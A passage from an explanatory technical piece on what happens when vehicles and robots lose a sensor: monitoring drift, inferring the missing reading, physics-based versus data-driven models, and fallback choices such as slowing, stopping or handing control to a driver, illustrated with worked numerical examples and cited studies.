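A shift in this relationship often affects the surviving readings too. Clear nights tend to be drier, and the air cools faster after sunset, so a vehicle with a humidity sensor might record unusual readings even though its road sensor has failed. Monitoring the surviving readings for drift takes little computation and can run all the time. It should cover the readings jointly, because air temperature and humidity may each look normal while their combination is new.

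Sanderink tested a monitor of this kind on photographs, using a score computed from the inputs alone that predicts how wrong a model will be. Averaged over 10,000 images, the score recognised damaged photographs with an AUROC of 0.955. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the images stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. That result follows from the set-up and isn't independent evidence, but it shows how a monitor with an excellent test score can completely miss this kind of change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also reports that every measure in a set of monitoring measures showed exactly zero change, in both applications tested, when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

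Drift monitoring also raises alarms for harmless changes. A cold spell makes the air temperature readings unusual, but the road temperature may still depend on the air temperature exactly as it did in the records.

Another check is to infer the missing reading from separate groups of sensors and compare the answers. Suppose one formula estimates the road temperature from the air temperature and another from wheel slip. On a clear night, the air formula gives 0.75 °C, while the wheel slip suggests a frozen road. This disagreement is useful because wheel slip depends on the road itself. Two formulas based on two air thermometers would agree, but both would be 4 degrees too warm. Agreement is reassuring only if the formulas would go wrong in different ways, and the surviving readings can't establish that.

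The last readings before the failure are better evidence, because they include the sensor that is now missing. If the road sensor had been reading 4 degrees below its predicted value, the relation may already have changed. Averaging over many nights would make the 4-degree difference clear, as it does for a biased sensor, but a sensor with a bias of −4 °C produces the same residuals. A sensor that is about to fail may well be drifting, so its last readings are also its least trustworthy. They also can't be used to tell whether the sky cleared after the cable broke.

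Some failed sensors work again intermittently, as when a loose connector makes contact again, and the system can then compare their readings directly with the inferred ones. If it flags an average difference of more than three standard deviations, it would detect the 4-degree shift 82% of the time with nine readings from separate nights, and 99% with 16. An engineer could get the same information by measuring the road temperature with a handheld thermometer on a few nights.

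Research on concept drift, the usual name for a change in how outcomes relate to inputs, supports this. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes detectors that need correct outcomes for only part of the data and can find a changed relation even when the inputs look the same. Sanderink found something similar in a model that ranked up to 100 stocks. A monitor based on the inputs recognised bad days barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, while one that used partial outcomes as they arrived reached 0.796 in a related test. The difference is in the direction the proof predicts, but the numbers may not mean much elsewhere, because the study is a single-author preprint on historical data and the underlying stock model failed its own acceptance test.

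Readings from a recovered sensor can still mislead if it recovers only under certain conditions. A sensor blocked by ice starts working again when the ice melts, so its new readings all come from roads above freezing. They could make the inferred temperatures look too cold when they are actually too warm. This is less of a worry with a loose connector, unless the connector also responds to temperature.

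### Physical relations and correlations

A relation fixed by physics should carry over to new conditions better than a correlation, because it doesn't depend on where the records came from. The correlation between air and road temperature reflects the mixture of skies, winds and surfaces in the data. A heat balance applies under any sky. If the ground below supplies no heat and the temperature is steady, the heat that the road loses to the sky equals the heat it takes from the air:

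L = h × (air temperature − road temperature)

Here L is the net loss to the sky in watts per square metre, and h is the heat that the air delivers per square metre for each degree of difference between the air and the road. On a cloudy night, with h = 10 and L = 22.5, the road is 2.25 degrees colder than the air, so it is at 0.75 °C when the air is at 3 °C. On a clear night, with L = 62.5 and the air at the same temperature, the road is at −3.25 °C. The same equation accounts for both regions and explains the 4-degree shift.

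But the vehicle doesn't measure L, and without it the equation still holds but can't determine the road temperature. The coefficient h also varies, rising with the wind. If it doubles to 20, the road on the clear night warms to about −0.1 °C. An engineer who fits h to records from sheltered roads has put a correlation back into the physical formula. The equation also leaves out heat from the ground, which can matter a lot in autumn.

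Road traffic is a real example of this mixture. *When Does Physics Beat Data?* (2026) estimates traffic at places without working detectors, partly by using the conservation law that cars don't appear or vanish between two points on a road without exits. On some motorways, a network without physics fitted the monitored locations best, but the models that included the law were more accurate at the unmonitored ones. Further tests showed that the gain came from the law itself, not from the smoother estimates it produces. The physical model also needs a formula for how speed falls as traffic gets denser, which the researchers fitted separately to each road. Snow would change this formula but not the conservation law. On densely monitored roads, plain statistical interpolation between neighbouring sensors was more accurate than the physical models when 30% of the sensors were held out. The physical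 models did better there only when fewer sensors remained.

Training a model on both solved examples and physical equations can greatly reduce its error outside the training conditions. *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tests models that predict the magnetic field that confines the plasma in a fusion reactor. A model trained only on solved examples had an error of 10.17% outside its training range, 39.8 times its error inside. A model trained only on the equations had about the same error outside the range, 10.37%. Combining the equations with a few solved examples reduced the error to 4.76%.

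*Bridging battery design and health assessment through virtual sensing and physics-informed learning* (2026) reports an even wider gap. For battery cells absent from training, a physics-informed model estimated lifetime with an error of 20 to 24%, while purely data-driven models were off by more than 110%. An estimate of zero would be off by 100%, so the comparison mostly shows that the data-driven models were very poor.

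It also matters how engineers include the physics. The common method adds a penalty during training whenever the network's output violates an equation. This makes violations rarer in the training conditions but doesn't prevent them elsewhere. *Physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling for immersed boundary systems* (2026) compared this method with building the physical structure into the network's computation, using both to predict flow around solid objects. On unseen conditions, the network trained with the penalty accumulated errors and eventually diverged, much like a network without any physics. The network with the built-in structure stayed much more accurate, though it also did worse outside its training range. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (2026), a review of such methods for electrochemical devices, reports that one popular kind of network trained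 with a physics penalty is unreliable outside its training range, while another kind extrapolates better.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, found that most evidence that physics-informed models generalise better comes from conditions the training data already covered. Some of the models had also trained on extra simulated data, so their advantage may come from having seen more conditions rather than from the physics.

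It makes sense for a vehicle's model to rely most on physical relations whose inputs are all measured. Two wheel speeds determine the rate of turn whether the sky is clear or cloudy, as long as the wheels don't slip. The weather-station formulas that inferred temperature from humidity and dew point worked well a year after training for the same reason. The link between air and road temperature is more likely to change because it also depends on unmeasured conditions such as cloud cover.

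### Measured errors in changed environments

Few experiments measure how much worse inferred readings get when the environment changes. The racing-car estimator from the section on training was tested on an unfamiliar track, but it estimated sideways velocity rather than restoring lost readings. Rautela and Scheinker (2026) come closer in *SensOFormer*. They trained a network to fill in missing readings from particle accelerators and tested it on the accelerator at Los Alamos, using held-out data from the training years (2019 to 2024) and new data from 2025. The table gives the average error of their largest model in the sensors' own units, which differ between sensors.

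| Readings hidden | Training years | New year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.71 | 6.12 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 1.68 | 6.70 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 1.76 | 6.96 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.06 | 8.64 | 4.2 |

Testing on a new year hurt performance far more than hiding ten times as many readings. A larger model also helped less reliably on the new year. With half the readings hidden, the largest model, which had over 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, beat it by 21% on the training years but did slightly worse on the new year.

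The factor of four is only a rough guide to the effect of conditional shift. The 2025 data contain just 17 samples and a different set of sensors, and a few sensors with large values can dominate an average in raw units. Rautela and Scheinker mention changes in sensor statistics, operating conditions and available channels as possible causes, and the test can't separate their effects. The network had to restore scattered single values, with readings from neighbouring moments still available, and it would be harder to restore a whole night of missing readings from one sensor.

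They also tested the network on a Fermilab accelerator that wasn't in the training data, and they describe the transfer as successful. Its average error there was 149 with 5% of the readings hidden and 154 with 50% hidden. We can't tell whether 149 is good without knowing the error of a simple substitute, such as each sensor's average. The error barely depends on how many readings remain, which suggests that the network got little information from them.

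*Large Geometry Models Are Priors For Fast Physics Pretraining* (2026) shows this problem more clearly in an experiment that reconstructs hidden regions of the airflow around aircraft wings from a few sensors, without giving the model the wing's angle. At 18 to 19 degrees, steeper than any angle in training, an ordinary model had an error of 0.41 to 0.42 regardless of the number of sensors, which was worse than a model given only the wing's shape and no sensor readings. Pretraining on a large collection of shapes halved the error with 20 sensors and cut it by 57% with 100. The same pretraining reduced the error by only 26% in the main test, so a comparison under familiar conditions would have understated its value.

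A vehicle maker could run a more direct test with complete records from the cloudy and clear regions. Engineers would train the model on the cloudy region's records, hide the road temperatures in the clear region's records, and compare the inferred road temperatures with the hidden ones at the same air temperature. Holding air temperature fixed would separate conditional shift from a change in the weather, and the average difference would give a measured value for the limit assumed in the bounds above.

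## Acting on inferred readings

A vehicle that has lost its road sensor still has to choose a speed, even if the chance of ice could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Whether that range is too wide to act on depends on the consequences of each choice.

Suppose slowing down costs 1 in lost time and always prevents a skid. Driving on at normal speed costs nothing on an unfrozen road and 20 on a frozen one, where the vehicle skids. If p is the chance of ice, driving on costs 20p on average, so slowing down is the better choice when

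20p > 1, or p > 5%

The threshold for taking a precaution is the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the accident it prevents. At the model's estimate of 40%, driving on has an expected loss of 8. That falls to 1.2 if the true chance is 6% and rises to 17.2 if it is 86%. Slowing down has a loss of 1 whatever the road is like, so it is the better choice across that whole range, even though the model's estimate is poor.

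Suppose the road ahead climbs a steep hill where slowing down doesn't prevent a skid, and the only safe alternative is a detour with a loss of 12. The threshold rises to 12/20, or 60%, which is within the range.

| True chance of ice | Cost of driving on | Cost of the detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 | 12 | drive on |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | drive on |
| 86% | 17.2 | 12 | detour |

An engineer who trusts the estimate of 40% would let the vehicle drive on. One who wants the lowest cost in the worst case would choose the detour, because it costs 12 and driving on could cost 17.2. A third rule minimises the most that a choice could cost beyond the better alternative. It favours driving on, which could cost at most 5.2 more than the detour, while the detour could cost 10.8 more than driving on. The sensor readings don't determine which rule to use, so someone has to choose it before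 the sensor fails.

If a test could show for certain whether the hill is icy, the vehicle would take the detour only on icy nights, and its average loss would be 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 instead of 8. The test is therefore worth up to 3.2. On the flat road it would be worth at most 0.6, because the loss from slowing down is so small.

Since the consequences matter this much, engineers should score inferred readings by the decisions they lead to as well as by their error. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) uses both measures for models used in fusion research. When sensors failed just before a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), filling half of the critical period with averages raised one network's error from 1.55 to 1.88. No simple filling rule could restore the lost information. Scoring the models by the alarms they raised gave different results.

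### Five fallback options

The vehicle has more options than driving on and slowing down. They run roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

| Option | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Continue as normal | an action that is right for every plausible value of the missing reading |
| Continue with tighter limits | a speed or distance that is safe for the worst plausible value |
| Gather information | time, and a test that is safe whatever the answer |
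| Hand over | a person or system that senses the situation better and is ready in time |
| Stop | a safe place, and enough working sensors to reach it |

Tighter limits can make the missing reading irrelevant. The vehicle in the earlier example stops in 30 metres on a bare road and 90 on ice. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the vehicle slows to 58% of its original speed (√(30/90)), it can stop within 30 metres even on ice. From 50 km/h, that means slowing to 29 km/h.

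The same rule can require different actions in different places. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, suggest programming general reactions such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", and defining separately how each machine should carry them out. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery robot on a factory floor would stop at once. Their principles came from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, so they are untested design advice.

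A robot whose path is blocked by an unknown object, for example, could gather information by looking the object up online or prodding it gently to find out whether it is an empty box. A vehicle without a road sensor could brake lightly on a straight, empty stretch and measure how much its wheels slip. Such tests often need equipment that the normal task doesn't, so engineers have to install it in advance.

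A system that moves between these options also has to avoid switching back and forth. *PRAM-R* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose which of a car's sensors to rely on, and sets two thresholds for each sensor. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the car stops using a sensor when its reliability score falls to 0.5 and resumes only when the score reaches 0.7, so a score wavering around 0.6 causes no switch. In artificial stress tests, this cut switching by 87.2%.

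### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping often works as a last resort for a robot arm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which stops a robot if either of two detectors raises a warning. One detects erratic behaviour by comparing the actions the controller plans from one moment to the next. The other detects when a robot behaves consistently but makes no progress on its task. The second detector matters for inferred readings because a constant error in an inferred reading can make a robot consistently do the wrong thing.

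An aircraft has to keep flying on whatever readings it has until it can land. A car can stop, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) warns that stopping at high speed because of missing data could be fatal.

Suppose a car stops in its lane because fog has blinded its cameras. The same fog hides the car from drivers behind it until they are close. A driver who is travelling at 108 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If the fog limits visibility to 80 metres, that driver hits the stopped car at about 79 km/h.

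Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. It can't do this if it waits until its last sensor fails, so it should start looking for a place to stop while it still has more working sensors than it needs, even if it could drive on for a while.

### How errors feed back

As in the Lexus test, an error that changes how a car moves also changes its next readings, so small errors can build up. Suppose a car infers its position in the lane, and at every step the inference adds 0.1 metres to the car's deviation from the centre:

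new deviation = a × old deviation + 0.1

The number a is small if the steering removes most of the old deviation, and above 1 if, as the car moves off-centre, the estimates get worse faster than the steering can correct.

| a | Deviation after 20 steps | Deviation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.9 | 0.9 m | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 5.7 m | grows without limit |

A test on recorded data would give an error of 0.1 metres in all three cases. The recording comes from a car that somebody drove correctly, so every step starts from the centre of the lane.

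Recorded data can also contain a relation that disappears once the system takes control. Suppose the model infers the chance of ice from the vehicle's speed. Of 1,000 recorded nights with the air at 3 °C, the road was frozen on 400. The human drivers could see the ice, and they drove slowly on 95% of the nights when the road was frozen and 10% of the nights when it was not.

| Speed in the records | Frozen | Unfrozen | Chance of ice |
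|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 380 | 60 | 86% |
| Normal | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |

Guessing from speed alone is right on 920 of the 1,000 recorded nights. But taking over the driving causes a conditional shift, because a speed the vehicle chooses itself carries no information about the road. If the vehicle sets off at normal speed, the model gives a 3.6% chance of ice, which is below the 5% threshold, so the vehicle keeps its speed and skids on every frozen night. If it sets off slowly, it never speeds up.

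Accuracy on recorded data doesn't show that a model is safe to use for control. *PRAM-R* reports that its planned paths stayed about as accurate as those of a system that always used every sensor, but it measured this on nuScenes recordings, where the plans couldn't affect how the car moved.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) traced the effects of degraded sensing through the stages of a robot's planner. In a test on recorded histories, replacing only the latest observation with a fresh one moved the planner's decisions closer to those made with clean data in 7 of 10 pairs. For the first action, the median distance to the clean decision fell by 17%. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that the robot would recover its path or complete its task.

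### Driving with a partly damaged sensor

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine its next readings. The Lexus skidpad test was one, but most are run in simulators. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the CARLA driving simulator to test a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images and lidar data. It focuses mainly on local damage, such as mud on part of a lens. Ignoring the whole camera would then mean missing a traffic light that is visible in the clean part of the image.

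During training, a program adds one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults and records the damage M to each pixel, from 0 for none to 1 for total. The network learns to output a number V that measures how unreliable each area is, with the target

V = (V for the clean data) × e^(αM)

For most outputs α is 3, so a destroyed pixel should get a value about 20 times that of a clean one. The network then multiplies the features from each area by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. This shrinks the features from damaged areas before they can affect the planned path. Another weight sets the relative influence of the camera and the lidar, and neither sensor's share falls below 15%.

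The test used 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, and the faults stayed the same throughout each route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The table gives averages over three runs. TransFuser is an earlier network that combines the two sensors without estimating the damage.

| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
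|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Tao and colleagues' network | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The new network did best in all three conditions. With three runs per model, its leads over TransFuser are only about 1.7 to 2.6 times their standard errors, so leading in every condition is more convincing evidence than any single lead. If TransFuser didn't train on the simulated faults, some of the new network's advantage may come from having trained on them rather than from its new way of combining sensors.

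The comparison lacks two important baselines. There is no score with healthy sensors, so we can't tell how much the damage cost. There is also no score for the healthy sensor alone. When the camera fails, the obvious fallback is to drive on lidar, but the table only shows how badly a car drives on the damaged camera. (A car with only lidar can't see traffic lights, so it might not have done well either.)

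The scores are also low in absolute terms. With a damaged camera, the new network drove better than TransFuser but still not safely. It completed 91% of the route on average, but infractions roughly halved its score.

Tao and colleagues found that a shift in the camera's colours raised the network's unreliability figure by only 10%. When a sensor's signal is lost completely, the network can no longer identify which areas are reliable, so they recommend adding a separate health signal or a fallback policy. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its whole planned path. A safety controller could use that estimate to choose among the fallback options, for example by slowing the car when the uncertainty rises.

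### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller, called a policy, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such policies can be very fragile when sensors fail. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested two policies in a racing simulator while randomly blocking the sensors for engine speed and track position. At a blocking probability of 50%, a neural network crashed after 21 metres on one track and 71 on another. A policy written as a readable program lasted 1,976 and 1,477 metres on the same tracks, although it relied heavily on the blocked sensors. At 90%, the program lasted only 200 and 287 metres.

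Training models with sensor failures helps them cope when sensors fail. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated traffic lights whose sensors failed in bursts, and found that controllers trained without failures were very unreliable. But *MEMBOT* (2025), which trains robots to act under intermittent sensing, notes that few studies focus on sensor dropout and that most don't model lasting outages.

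A policy with a memory can use earlier readings to make up for missing ones. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of policy on four simulated walking and running robots. A feed-forward network uses only the current readings. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step. A transformer can look back at any of the recent readings it has stored.

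The failures follow a two-layer Markov process, in which the chance of failing or recovering depends only on the current state. Each sensor has its own on-off state, and so does each of three groups of sensors, which might share a power line. A sensor delivers data only if both it and its group are on. The long-run share of time that either layer is on equals

recovery probability / (failure probability + recovery probability)

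At each step, single sensors failed with probability 1% and groups of sensors with probability 55%. Both recovered with probability 90%. Single sensors were therefore up 99% of the time and groups 62% of the time. A sensor worked only when both it and its group were up, which was about 61% of the time. The policy received zeros for missing readings and a mask that marked them.

Each type of policy was trained eight times, and each trained copy was tested for 100 episodes. When every sensor worked, the feed-forward network often did best, because the current readings already contained what it needed. When sensors failed, its reward fell the most on average, and the transformer had the highest median reward on all four robots. The recurrent networks rarely beat the feed-forward network, and only slightly when they did.

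This is good evidence for brief gaps but weak evidence for a sensor that stays dead. A group is off 38% of the time, but once off, it has only a 10% chance of still being off at the next step. The average group outage lasts 1.1 steps. It would last 1.6 if each step independently had a 38% chance of being off, so the failures the paper calls persistent are less persistent than chance would make them. The missing value was nearly always available one step earlier, so a feed-forward network that kept each sensor's last reading would have been a useful comparison.

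Other designs might work better for longer gaps. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* argues that transformers are poorly suited to tasks where a policy observes only part of the situation, and reports strong results from a type of recurrent network that did badly in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' test. The results may differ because a transformer is well suited to looking back one step and a recurrent network to keeping track of something over a long period.

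Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a limit on the average reward lost to failures:

average loss ≤ (L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ)) × Σ (1 − π_i) h_i

For sensor i, 1 − π_i is the share of time without data and h_i is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how strongly the action responds to the readings, and L_Q measures how strongly future reward responds to the action. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count, and with the γ = 0.99 used here, 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The limit rises in proportion to the time each sensor is out, which is graceful degradation. The limit is also lower for a policy that reacts less sharply to its readings.

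The proof assumes that failures are independent of the robot's state. Ice on a sensor would break this assumption. Feedback can also break it, because in an outage of several steps the robot acts on zeros in the early steps, so its later state depends on the outage. The error is probably small for one-step outages, but it could be large for a sensor that fails permanently.

### Handing over to a person

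Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, trained a manager that decides at every moment whether a person or an automated system should drive. Both drivers were simulated and followed the same rules, but could see different things. Fog, darkness, blocked areas or an inability to recognise a certain colour could impair either driver.

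The manager receives both drivers' views and learns from a single reward at the end of each trip. The reward is 100 for arriving or −100 for failing, minus 1 for every time step and every handover it immediately reverses. Whenever at least one driver could see well enough, the manager avoided every collision. A manager that chose at random had up to 26 avoidable collisions in the same kind of test.

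Handing over control helps only if the other driver can see what the first one can't, so the learned manager usually failed too when both drivers were impaired. At a four-way junction, its average reward was typically about −25 when at least one driver could cope, and as low as −186 when neither could.

The manager also switched between drivers far too often for a real person. At one junction in fog, with both drivers able to cope, it made about 31 ordinary changes and 16 immediate reversals in roughly 18 seconds of driving. The simulation allows this because it assumes both drivers are always alert and ready. It also gives the manager a picture of what the person can see, which a real car doesn't have.

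Readiness can decide whether handing over is a good idea at all. Suppose that in a certain fog the automated system would crash 5% of the time, an alert driver 1% and a surprised driver 20%. If the driver is alert with probability r, handing over is safer when

0.01r + 0.20(1 − r) < 0.05

which requires r to be above 79%. The late warnings in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating would push r down, because even an attentive driver needs time to understand what the car has missed. A car that slows down before it asks for help gives the driver more of that time, and makes a crash less severe if nobody takes over.
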